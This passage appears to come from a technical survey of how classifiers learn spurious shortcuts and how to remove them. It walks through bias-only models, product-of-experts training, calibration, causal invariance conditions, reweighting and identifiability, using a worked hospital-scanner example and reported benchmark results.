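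Achara and colleagues also weakened the network's internal features in shortcut regions and strengthened them in regions relevant to the task. For a transformer trained on Waterbirds, this narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 9.7 points and raised overall accuracy by 3.7 points. Weakening features in shortcut regions alone was less reliable on tissue slides and skin photographs, probably because staining, colour calibration and other traces of the source affect the whole image. The method also needs labels for the suspected cue, so it can only locate cues that someone has already thought of.

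*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that needs no such list. The method silences short segments of a recording to find which ones drive a classifier's prediction, then has six audio-language models describe those segments. A language model condenses the descriptions for 30 recordings of a class into a few concepts, and the researchers keep those that at least three of the six audio models support.

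To test this, they trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse on recordings without the accompanying sound, which suggests that those four had learned the shortcut. In one case, women's voices accompanied the sound of liquids in training. Without the voices, the classifier's recall, averaged over liquid and other recordings, fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

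The procedure exposed three of these four shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speech for liquids. For birds accompanied by wind, it returned only "continuous sound", which a listener would have to follow up. In the fifth pair, dogs and clocks, the classifier had not learned the shortcut, and the procedure correctly did not report a clock. It also wrongly described applause as an explosion and a small dog's yelps as sneezing, so a person still has to check the results.

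### Deciding whether a feature is spurious

When the hospital finds a feature, it has to ask what links the feature to the label and whether that link will hold where the model is used. The disease causes the lesion, so that link should hold in other hospitals. The tag may be common on diseased scans because technicians use it for patients from a particular ward, and technicians at another hospital may not do this. Similarly, He and colleagues point out that the link between "not" and contradiction may disappear in sentences that ordinary users write.

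Sometimes labelling produces the cue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and identifies the step that caused the failure. In τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, replaying the attempt could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the step was labelled by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always chose the last step therefore almost always matched the label where verifiable failures were rare. Among the verified failures, the correct step tended to lie in the middle, and even the best rule based on position did little better than chance. A model that learned to use the position of the step would have learned the labelling convention, so the remedy in this case is to correct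 the labels.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view. They argue that for complex language tasks, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious, because understanding a sentence means combining its words. They call a task a competency problem if knowing that a sentence contains a given word leaves all labels equally likely. By this standard, even the link between "amazing" and a positive film review is an artifact. They also show that human bias makes larger datasets depart further from this standard, and that subtler biases than earlier work had described inappropriately affect models.

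*Informativeness and Invariance* replies that correlation with the label is a poor guide to which features matter. A word can correlate with the label even if changing the word would never change the label. Conversely, if "not" negates praise as often as criticism in a collection of reviews, it has no correlation with the label, though adding or deleting it changes the meaning. Since almost every word correlates with some label, the paper concludes that researchers need domain knowledge to tell which correlations are a threat. Joshi and colleagues' distinction between necessity and sufficiency leads to a similar objection, since a word like "not" can be spurious and still necessary.

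These replies weaken the argument as a definition, but the statistics are still useful for screening. They produce a list of suspicious words, which researchers can then shorten by asking the two questions about origin and place of use.

### Bias-only models for known cues

If the hospital decides that the tag is spurious, the classifier it trained on the cropped corners can serve as the bias-only model. The hospital freezes this model and records the probability it assigns to each label on every training scan. A perfectly fitted tag-only model assigns the right label a probability of 0.9 on aligned scans and 0.1 on conflicting ones. If the model instead memorised individual scans, it would also assign the right label a high probability on conflicting scans, and the difference between the two groups would disappear.

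Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built bias-only models for several known cues:

| Task | Input to the bias-only model | What changes in the shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQA-CP) | One of 65 question types, such as "What color is" | The usual answer to each type |
| NLI (HANS) | Five measures of word overlap and similarity | Overlap no longer implies entailment |
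| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | How closely each sentence matches the question's words | An added sentence resembles the question but does not answer it |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA-CP) | Named-entity tags, which mark people, places and so on | Questions ask about a kind of entity left out of training |

In the image questions, for example, the most common answer to "What sport ..." is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. A model that receives only the question type will learn to answer "tennis" and cannot learn anything from the picture.

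Most of these models needed some adjustment. For HANS, Clark and colleagues made the bias-only model give "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probability, because overlap was meant to distinguish only entailment from the other two labels. They also balanced the training weights so that the model would not learn how common each label was. For SQuAD, they built a second version that ignored pronouns and numbers, because the added sentences never repeated the question's pronouns or numbers. Someone preparing for an unknown future change would not know this about the test set.

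He and colleagues' results on HANS show how much the choice of input matters. They report F1, which combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. On the pairs without entailment, their classifier with hand-built overlap features had an F1 of zero, which means it had captured the overlap cue almost perfectly. The hypothesis-only classifier scored between 17 and 44 there because it had not learned that cue. A bias-only model should fail badly on examples where its cue misleads, so testing it on a few such examples is a useful check.

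### Bias-only models for unknown cues

When researchers don't know the cue, they can limit the model's capacity instead of its input, hoping that a weak model will learn the cue and little else. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a model with limited capacity mostly learns superficial patterns. Its weak model, TinyBERT, has two layers and 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million parameters in the main model. When trained on all of MNLI, the weak model was right 67% of the time and the main model 84%.

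Sanh and colleagues then examined 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis (43% of the 1,000). It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of these the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. The model had thus picked up two cues that researchers had already identified by hand. It also seemed to associate words like "dull" and "boring" with contradiction. Sorting errors this way can itself reveal cues, though people tend to recognise the ones they already know about.

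In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train a second model with the main model's architecture on very few examples, because they assume that a network learns cues before the signal. To test this, they added a number to 30% of the MNLI training examples, and in most of those the number matched the label. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test examples where the number matched the label and nearly 0% on those where it didn't.

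Stopping training early left the model too unsure of its predictions. After one pass through 5,000 examples, it gave most of its chosen labels a probability of about 0.4, hardly more than the one third expected from guessing. Three passes through 2,000 examples produced a confident model. Utama and colleagues applied this model to the rest of the training set, which it had not seen. They treated an example as probably aligned if the model was confidently right and as probably conflicting if it was confidently wrong. Overconfidence makes this sorting easier but makes the probabilities less accurate, which matters if a posterior is later divided by them.

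Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) offer another way to separate cue and signal in *DeNetDM*, using network depth. Surprisingly, the deeper network learns the cue. Their argument depends on a feature's rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions it takes up in the network's representation. A cue such as colour has a low rank, and the shape of a digit has a higher one. They prove that if several features predict the label equally well, an upper bound on the probability that a feature of rank r survives to depth d shrinks in proportion to r^(−d). At a depth of three layers, this factor is 1/8 for a feature of rank 2 and 1/64 for a feature of rank 4.

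Measurements on Colored MNIST agreed with the theory. In untrained networks, both colour and digit became harder to decode as depth increased, but the effect was stronger for the digit. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues then trained a deep and a shallow network together, summing their features to make one prediction. The deep network came to rely on colour, which left the shallow one to learn the digit. When both networks had the same depth, either one or both could come to rely on colour.

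This seems to contradict the assumption that small models learn the cue, but the set-ups differ. TinyBERT trained alone and could learn whatever was easiest, while the shallow network trained alongside a deep one that already relied on the colour, which left the shallow one to learn something else. We can't tell in advance from a model's size or depth what it will have learned.

Methods for unknown cues may also need some knowledge of the cue. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues chose their settings with a small validation set in which the cue was labelled and no longer predicted the class. Clark and colleagues (2020) used development data from the shifted distribution, though they settled on one setting for all their tasks. Utama and colleagues kept their shifted test sets for evaluation.

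A dataset can contain several cues, and one weak model may miss some of them. Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023), in *Partition-and-Debias*, found that 43.75% of the young people in CelebA were labelled female, attractive and wearing lipstick, all of which were cues for youth. They also trained an 18-layer network on digit images with seven cues and put probes after each of its four blocks. The probes detected texture best after the first block, position and scale after the last, and most other cues after the third. A bias-only model built from one part of a network may therefore detect some cues well and others poorly. Li and colleagues instead attach a separate cue classifier to each block.

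### When a weak model also learns the signal

If a bias-only model has learned part of the signal, the main model may fail to learn that part. Suppose a weak model in the scanner example learns both features and gives a scan with tag and lesion the full odds of disease, 9 × 4 = 36. If the hospital then trains a main model to supply what the weak model lacks, the main model has nothing left to learn and will ignore the lesion as well as the tag.

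Clark and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020. When they trained a low-capacity model alone, froze it and used it as the bias-only model, the main model always did poorly, sometimes little better than chance. They had picked low-capacity models that performed well by themselves. The one for animal photographs was right about 81% of the time. Sanh and colleagues followed the same steps and obtained a more robust main model, perhaps because their low-capacity model, TinyBERT, was much weaker for its task.

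But even TinyBERT may have learned some of the signal. On HANS, it was right on 99.8% of the pairs with entailment and 0.4% of those without, as we would expect from a model that used only word overlap. It was also right on 46.7% of a hard subset of MNLI, made up of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so it must have used more than the hypothesis there. It could have used word overlap, but it could also have learned a little about how the meanings of the two sentences relate.

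To avoid the problem, Clark and colleagues trained the weak and strong models at the same time, with the loss

loss = L(combined prediction, label) + 0.2 × L(weak model's prediction, label),

where L is the cross-entropy. The second term rewards the weak model for predicting the label by itself, so simple patterns tend to end up there, while the strong model takes the patterns that the weak one cannot represent. The method also pushes the two models towards conditional independence given the label. It fits each model's final layer to predict the label as well as possible by itself before combining the two. If both models held the same piece of information, the combined prediction would count it twice and the loss would rise, so training tends to remove it from one of them.

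This still depends on the two models differing in capacity. When they were the same size, the results were often worse than without debiasing. On the animal photographs, a weak model that branched off after the main network's first block worked best. Branching off after the second block helped less, and branching off after the third made the results worse.

Some simple patterns are also worth keeping. For example, a question that starts with "How many" calls for a number, whatever the picture shows. A weak model will learn this along with a tendency to answer "2", and discarding the model loses both. Clark and colleagues therefore used the weak model at test time to rule out answers to which it assigned extremely low probability, and used the strong model to choose among the rest. They set the threshold so that it would remove the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on in-distribution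 data.

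## Splitting the posterior into a cue part and a signal part

A bias-only model estimates p(y | b), the probability of each label y given only the spurious cue b. What the hospital wants is p(y | g), the probability of each label given only the intended signal g. If cue and signal are conditionally independent given the label, one formula connects both of these to the full posterior:

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | b) × p(y | g) / p(y)

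Here x is the whole input and p(y) is the share of training examples with label y. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we have to rescale the right-hand side to make the probabilities of all labels sum to one.

### Deriving the formula

Clark and colleagues derive this formula in their 2019 paper. They treat the input as consisting of the cue and everything else, so p(y | x) = p(y | b, g). The derivation has three steps:

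1. Apply Bayes' rule to the label and the cue, taking the signal as known throughout: p(y | b, g) = p(y | g) × p(b | y, g) / p(b | g). The denominator is the same for every label, so it drops out when we rescale.
2. Apply conditional independence, which lets us drop the signal: p(b | y, g) = p(b | y).
3. Apply Bayes' rule again, now to the cue and the label alone: p(b | y) = p(y | b) × p(b) / p(y). The factor p(b) is also the same for every label and drops out.

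This leaves p(y | g) × p(y | b) / p(y). We divide by p(y) because p(y | g) and p(y | b) each reflect how common the label is, so their product counts the label's frequency twice.

With two labels, the formula is simpler in odds: the odds given the whole input are the odds given the cue, times the odds given the signal, divided by the prior odds. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, write it as

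log-odds(x) = log-odds(g) + λ(b), where λ(b) = log [ p(b | y = 1) / p(b | y = 0) ].

In the scanner example, a tag adds log 9, or 2.2, to the log-odds of disease, and its absence subtracts 2.2, whatever the rest of the scan shows.

### Why the signal part comes from division

It would be simpler to remove the cue from the input and train a classifier on the rest. But Clark and colleagues point out that this is usually impossible. Cropping out the tag would leave other traces of the hospital in the scan, and deleting "not" would change what a sentence means. It is much easier to isolate the cue than to isolate everything except the cue, so we rearrange the formula to get the signal part from quantities that we can estimate:

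p(y | g) ∝ p(y | x) × p(y) / p(y | b)

Most methods do this division indirectly, by multiplying the main model's probabilities by the bias-only model's during training and fitting the product to the labels. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that the best-fitting main model is then proportional to p(y | x) / p(y | b). Weighting each training example by 1 / p(y | b) leads to the same model.

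Neither procedure includes the factor p(y), and Clark and colleagues' reason for omitting it depends on the dataset. In MNLI, the labels are equally common, so the factor makes no difference. In their question-answering tasks, where the model selects a position in a passage, the bias-only model cannot easily learn how common each label is. In the questions about images, they want to remove the influence of common answers anyway.

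If some labels are more common than others and their frequencies still matter, leaving out p(y) gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose only 10% of the hospital's scans show disease, so the prior odds are 1/9. A scan with a tag and a lesion then has odds of 1/9 × 9 × 4 = 4, and the tag alone gives odds of 1. Dividing 4 by 1 gives 4, or an 80% chance of disease. Multiplying by the prior odds corrects this to 4/9, or 31%. Without this step, the main model would behave as if half of all scans were diseased and raise too many false alarms.

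### Dividing out the scanner tag

In the original scanner example, half the scans are diseased, so we can ignore p(y). A scan with a lesion and no tag has full odds of 4/9. The tag-only model assigns odds of 1/9 to every scan without a tag. Dividing the full odds by the tag-only odds gives 4, which matches the data, where 400 of the 500 scans with a lesion are diseased.

| Tag | Lesion | Full odds | Tag-only odds | Odds after division | Probability of disease |
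|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36 | 9 | 4 | 80% |
| Yes | No | 9/4 | 9 | 1/4 | 20% |
| No | Yes | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4 | 80% |
| No | No | 1/36 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 20% |

After division, the probability depends only on the lesion. The decision changes for the 260 scans where the tag and lesion disagree. The main model therefore matches the lesion-only classifier's 80% accuracy at both hospitals.

The division works only if the data contain conflicting scans. If every diseased scan had a tag and no healthy scan did, both the full posterior and the tag-only model would give a tagged scan zero probability of being healthy. The signal part would then be 0/0, which is undefined.

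### When the bias-only model is overconfident

Suppose the tag-only model gives tagged scans a 98% chance of disease, although only 90% of them are diseased. For a scan with both a tag and a lesion, we then divide the odds of 36 by 49 instead of 9. The result is a 42% chance of disease, so the main model classifies the scan as healthy. If the tag-only model is equally overconfident about scans without a tag, a scan with neither feature gets odds of 49/36, and the main model classifies it as diseased.

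The main model now labels every tagged scan healthy and every untagged scan diseased. It still relies on the tag, but in the opposite direction, and it correctly classifies only 10% of the scans at the first hospital and half at the second.

Smaller errors would not have changed any decision. As long as the tag-only model gives tagged scans a probability between 69% and 97%, and is off by the same amount on untagged ones, every decision depends only on the lesion. The range is narrower when the lesion is less informative. If lesions appeared on 60% of diseased scans and 40% of healthy ones, the tag-only probability would have to be between 86% and 93%.

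Xiong and colleagues prove a general version of this for two equally common labels. Once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a threshold, further increases make the main model less likely to predict the label best supported by the signal alone. The threshold tends to be lower when the signal leaves more doubt about the label.

They also prove that the main model disagrees with the full posterior's most likely label exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than the full posterior does. For a scan with a tag and no lesion, the tag-only model gives 90% and the full posterior 69%, so the decision switches to healthy, as it should. For a scan with both, the full posterior gives 97.3%, so the decision stays the same if the tag-only model gives 90% but switches if it gives 98%. Overconfidence in the tag-only model can therefore lower in-distribution accuracy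 as well.

### What calibration achieves in practice

Xiong and colleagues found that existing bias-only models were poorly calibrated, so they added a calibration step before training the main model. They called the procedure MoCaD, for modelling, calibrating and debiasing, and tried two calibration methods. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number. In the scanner example, a temperature of 1.77 would lower the tag-only model's 98% to 90%. The Dirichlet calibrator fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities, so it can correct each label differently and change which label is most likely.

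The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over five runs. For the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the bias-only model received the claim without the evidence. For MNLI, it received measures of word overlap.

| Training | FEVER (in-distribution) | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | MNLI (in-distribution) | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 56.5 ± 0.9 | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 61.2 ± 3.2 |
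| Product of experts | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 62.0 ± 1.3 | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 68.1 ± 3.4 |
| With temperature scaling | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 63.3 ± 0.9 | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 2.8 |
| With Dirichlet calibrator | 87.1 ± 1.0 | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 1.5 |

The gain on FEVER-Symmetric, from 62.0% to 65.9%, is well above the variation between runs, but the gain on HANS, from 68.1% to 70.7%, is smaller than the standard deviation of the uncalibrated method. The Dirichlet calibrator also made the bias-only models more accurate, raising the word-overlap model from 54.8% to 69.9%, so better calibration may not explain all of its advantage. Temperature scaling, which leaves the bias-only model's accuracy unchanged, gained only about one point.

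Results elsewhere were mixed. On a second version of FEVER-Symmetric, the Dirichlet calibrator raised the product of experts' accuracy from 65.9 ± 0.6 to 69.1 ± 0.8. When the bias-only model for MNLI received only the hypothesis, calibration left accuracy at 79.4% on one hard subset and raised it from 76.8 ± 2.4 to 77.6 ± 2.1 on another. Calibration lowered accuracy on HANS from 65.5 ± 3.7 to 62.7 ± 2.6 for a variant in which the main model learns how much weight to give the cue. Xiong and colleagues point out that their theory does not cover this variant.

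In-distribution accuracy changed largely as the theory predicts. Calibrating the overconfident word-overlap model improved the main model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data, while calibrating the underconfident hypothesis-only model slightly reduced it.

The gains were inconsistent on photographs, where texture was the cue. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary networks misclassify, the product of experts scored 31.8 ± 1.9 without calibration, 31.9 ± 1.1 with temperature scaling and 30.5 ± 1.2 with the Dirichlet calibrator. Xiong and colleagues suggest that calibration matters less here because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bird, whereas they often disagree about entailment. Similarly, in the scanner example, the decisions can tolerate a larger calibration error when the lesion is more informative.

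### When cue and signal are dependent

Even a perfectly calibrated bias-only model gives the wrong answer if the cue and the signal are dependent given the label. Suppose the technicians tend to tag scans on which someone has already noticed a lesion. Among diseased scans, 79% now have both the tag and the lesion, 11% have only the tag, 1% have only the lesion and 9% have neither. The proportions for healthy scans are unchanged.

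| Tag | Lesion | Share of diseased scans | Share of healthy scans | Full odds | Odds after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 79% | 2% | 39.5 | 4.4 |
| Yes | No | 11% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | 1% | 18% | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 9% | 72% | 0.13 | 1.1 |

A scan with a lesion and no tag gets odds of 0.5 instead of 4, so the main model classifies it as healthy. It classifies a scan with neither feature as diseased, so among untagged scans a lesion counts as evidence of health. If the second hospital tags half its scans at random, the main model will be right on 80% of the tagged scans and 20% of the untagged ones.

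The hospital could easily miss this problem. The tag still appears on 90% of diseased scans and the lesion on 80%, so checking each feature separately against the label gives the same figures as before. To find the dependence, the hospital would have to mark the lesions and count how often the lesion and the tag appear together among scans with the same label.

Clark and colleagues produced a similar failure in an experiment with MNLI. They put a token at the start of each hypothesis as the cue and another at the end to show whether the cue was reliable. In 80% of the examples, the cue matched the label with 90% probability, and in the rest it was random. The bias-only model received only the first token, so it relied on the cue equally in both cases. The main model also received the final token, and learned to cancel out the bias-only model's prediction whenever the cue was random. Tested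 alone, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label indicated by a random cue, whereas an unbiased model would assign it 33%. To correct this, they let the main model learn how much weight to give the cue on each example.

Another possible correction is to make the product less confident. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026), a paper on diagnosis from brain recordings, analyses two noisy measurements of the same quantity whose errors have a correlation of ρ. Multiplying the two estimates as if they were independent counts their shared evidence twice, so the result is overconfident whenever ρ is above zero. Raising each estimate to a power between 1/2 and 1 before multiplying corrects this. In this model the power is 1/(1 + ρ), or 2/3 when ρ is 0.5.

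No single power would correct the estimates for the dependent scanner data, because multiplying the tag and lesion odds makes some estimates too cautious and others too confident. An untagged scan with a lesion gets a 31% chance of disease when the true figure is 5%, and a scan with neither feature gets 3% when the true figure is 11%.

### What the causal structure implies

Whether independence is plausible depends on how the data were generated. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study predictors whose output would stay the same if the cue alone were changed. We can rarely observe what an input would have looked like with a different cue, so they derive conditions that such a predictor must satisfy on observed data.

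The answer depends on whether the label shapes the input or the input shapes the label. The label shapes the input when a disease causes a lesion, or when an NLI crowd worker receives a label and writes a hypothesis to fit it. Researchers call this the anti-causal direction. By contrast, when a site's users vote on whether a review is helpful, the text shapes the label.

The split also depends on why the cue correlates with the label. The two may have a common cause. For example, if people who review books are both more cheerful and more generous with helpfulness votes, positive reviews will seem more helpful. The correlation may also come from selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, genre will predict the rating.

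| Causal direction | Source of the link between cue and label | What the predictions must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shapes input | Common cause or selection | Independent of the cue given the label |
| Input shapes label | Common cause, no selection | Independent of the cue overall |
| Input shapes label | Selection, no common cause | Independent of the cue given the label |

The last row also requires the link to be "purely spurious", which means that once we know the cue, the part of the input that the cue does not affect is enough to predict the label.

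In the scanner example, a model that uses only the lesion classifies 80% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy scans as diseased, with or without a tag. Its predictions are therefore independent of the tag given the label. But it classifies 74% of all tagged scans as diseased and only 26% of untagged ones, because most tagged scans really are diseased. A training penalty for overall dependence on the tag would therefore count against the model the hospital wants.

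Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions by adding a penalty to BERT's training loss for differences between the distributions of its predictions. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to correlate with the score, then switched this cue and counted how often the predicted label changed. The penalty for dependence given the label, which is correct for these anti-causal data, reduced the changes to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced them to 2.8% at best and made the model less accurate. In another anti-causal test, on whether a review was about clothing, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment. On MNLI, with negation as the cue, the correct penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy but slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the wrong one gave no improvement.

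Satisfying the right condition is necessary for invariance to the cue but doesn't guarantee it. The condition applies to the distribution of predictions over many examples, so individual predictions can still change with the cue if the changes balance out. An invariant predictor may also be worse than necessary if the cue affects something useful. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes the review more helpful everywhere. A predictor that must not respond to anything affected by sentiment has to ignore that detail.

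### Reweighting the data to break the link

In anti-causal data, the two conditions become compatible if we first remove the correlation between label and cue. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, do this by weighting each training example by

p(y) × p(b) / p(y, b).

In the scanner example, each aligned scan gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, and each conflicting scan gets a weight of 0.25/0.05, or 5, so the 900 aligned scans have the same total weight as the 100 conflicting ones. After weighting, half the tagged scans are diseased, and lesions are equally common with and without a tag, so a model that uses only the lesion satisfies both conditions. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor for the weighted distribution uses only the signal, and that its average loss stays the same no matter how the link between cue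 and label changes.

Weighting increases variance. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted scans carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, because the 100 conflicting scans receive so much of the total weight. To reduce this variance, Makar and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the model's internal representations of examples with and without the cue. They also prove that using the penalty without the weights leads to inaccurate models.

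### Nuisance-randomised distillation

Reweighting is not enough if cue and signal are mixed within the same feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give an example with two measurements. One equals the label minus the cue, plus a lot of noise, and the other equals the label plus the cue, with almost no noise. A classifier trained on data with the cue randomised will still rely more on the precise measurement, and it will make errors when the cue becomes correlated with the label in a new way. The sum of the two measurements is safer, because the cue cancels out.

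Their method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), has two steps. "Nuisance" is their term for the variable behind the cue. The first step creates data in which label and cue are independent, either by weighting each example by p(y) / p(y | b) or by generating new examples. For the scanner, these weights are again 0.56 and 5. The second step trains a representation of the input to predict the label as well as possible in these data. A penalty applies if the representation and the label together give any information about the cue. In the example with two measurements, this penalty favours the sum. Puli and colleagues prove that, among representations that avoid the penalty, the one that best predicts the label in these data does at least as well as any other on the test data, whatever the link between cue and label there.

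NuRD needs the cue only during training, and the cue can be as complicated as a strip of pixels. Puli and colleagues used the border of each image as the cue for the birds and X-rays, and the most intense pixel for the coloured digits. In all three test sets, the link between cue and label was reversed. The table gives test accuracy for the version of NuRD that uses weights.

| Task | Ordinary training | NuRD | For comparison |
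|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 75% is the best possible without colour |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | 90% after training on balanced data |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 37% | 61% | 50% for guessing |

The X-ray data came from two collections, with 90% of the pneumonia images from one and 90% of the healthy images from the other. The image borders show traces of the source but no sign of pneumonia. NuRD's 61% accuracy here was better than guessing but still far from useful, and its accuracy on data like the training set fell from 89% to 75%. The version of NuRD that generates images scored only 41% on the X-rays, and on Waterbirds its classifiers did no better than chance on real photographs.

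Puli and colleagues also argue that requiring predictions never to vary with the cue can discard useful information. Suppose one scanner makes every image brighter. Once the data are randomised, the extra brightness by itself is not evidence of disease, but a model must account for it to estimate the density of a spot on the lung.

### Why one dataset cannot tell cue from signal

All these methods assume that someone has identified the cue, but no one can do that from the training data alone. If we swap the headings "tag" and "lesion" in the table of scanner counts, every number stays the same, but the signal is now the feature that agrees with the label on 90% of scans. *ZIN* (2022) proves the general result that, when data is pooled from several environments, such as hospitals, two processes with different stable features can produce the same distribution of inputs and labels.

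The paper illustrates this with a dataset of coloured digits in which colour is the stable feature and shape the spurious one. A method that infers environments from the pooled data performed poorly, but one given the environment of each example could still learn to use colour.

Knowing the cue is not always enough to isolate the signal, either. Matton and colleagues consider the case where someone has a trained language model but not its training data. This person can edit the cue in a text, for instance by changing a man's biography to a woman's, and compare the model's predictions. By the log-odds formula, the difference between the predictions shows how strongly the cue affects the model, but not what the model would predict from the signal alone.

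Suppose a classifier puts the odds of disease at 36 for a scan with a lesion and a tag, and at 4/9 for one with a lesion but no tag. With the tag frequencies in the scanner example, the odds from the signal alone are 4. But if the tag had appeared on half of diseased scans and 1.2% of healthy ones, the same two predictions would imply signal odds of 0.88. To choose between these answers, we need to know how often the tag occurred with each label in training.

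Matton and colleagues prove that averaging the predictions over the values of the cue, with any fixed weights, ranks the examples exactly as the signal would, though the probabilities are generally miscalibrated. In the scanner example, equal weights give a scan with a lesion a 64% chance of disease instead of 80%.

They tested this on models fine-tuned with a strong cue, which they reversed in the test data. The first task was to judge solutions to mathematics problems, with a user's opinion about whether the solution was correct as the cue. With fine-tuning on the labels only, equal averaging raised the AUC from 0.077 to 0.676. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the cue, and there the AUC rose from 0.378 to 0.945. Training on balanced data reached 0.791 on the first task and 0.945 on the second. The theory assumes that the edits change only the cue, which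 is easy to ensure when the cue is a sentence added at the end and harder for a biography.

Some methods divide a single dataset into groups and look for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) show that the labels must occur in the same proportions in every group, and that no part of the cue may predict the label equally well in all groups.

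Dividing the scans into aligned and conflicting groups meets both criteria if the tag is the only cue. But suppose the patient's ward also predicts the label correctly for 75% of scans, independently of the tag given the label. It then does so for 75% of the scans in each group, so the method will treat the ward as part of the signal. On MNLI, the groups that an existing method inferred also violated the requirement on proportions, because the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

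Assumptions about the cue can sometimes replace a second dataset. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning is enough to recover the internal direction corresponding to the cue. Part of the error shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The rest does not, but it is smaller for complex tasks and surprising correlations. If the cue goes naturally with the task, the assumptions fail and the guarantee doesn't apply, so a person has to inspect the candidate directions and decide whether any is spurious.

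### When removal is learnable

With data from several environments, the cue may be identifiable because its correlation with the label changes between them. Suppose one hospital tags 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones, while another tags 60% and 40%. The tag's correlation with disease is 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.2 at the second, while the lesion's is 0.6 at both.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse how much the environments must differ. They measure diversity by γ, the amount by which the cue's average value, given the signal, varies between environments. In their main model, the environments differ only in how the label affects the cue. If they do not differ at all, no amount of data can separate cue from signal. If they do, the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to

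k(d − k) / (E × γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k the number that belong to the signal and E the number of environments. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, while doubling the number of environments halves it. This result holds for a linear model with normally distributed features, and only if the environments differ along every spurious direction. A large difference in one cue does not help to expose another.

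Even when the data are sufficient, the computation may be too hard. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve from a moderate number of examples. They prove that any fast algorithm for these problems could be used to find a few predictive features among many, a task they assume is intractable. The result depends on that assumption and applies to the worst case. They also list conditions that make fast algorithms possible, such as a signal that involves few features, or a cue and signal that are uncorrelated within each environment. In simulations with 20 features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

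Diversity mattered most in these simulations. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of signal features correctly identified from 20% to 100%, while raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise collecting data from more varied environments when diversity is low, rather than more data from similar ones.

The evidence from real images is less direct. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training rose from 68% in the "low diversity" setting to 84% in the "high diversity" setting. But the high-diversity setting also reduced the shared bias from 0.9 to 0, so accuracy may have improved because the cue was weaker. On coloured digits, Zhou and colleagues varied the difference between environments directly. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84% for a method designed to find stable features. It rose almost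 as much, from 54% to 76%, for ordinary training, which doesn't use the environments.

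## Training the main model against the bias-only model

Product-of-experts training obtains the signal part without an explicit division, by fitting the product of the two models' probabilities to the labels. Clark and colleagues set out the procedure in their 2019 paper:

1. Train the bias-only model, freeze it, and record its log-probability for each label on every training example.
2. Add these to the main model's log-probabilities and apply the softmax function. The combined prediction is then c(y) ∝ m(y | x) × p(y | b), where m is the main model's probability.
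3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the combined prediction, and use it to update the main model only.
4. Deploy the main model alone.

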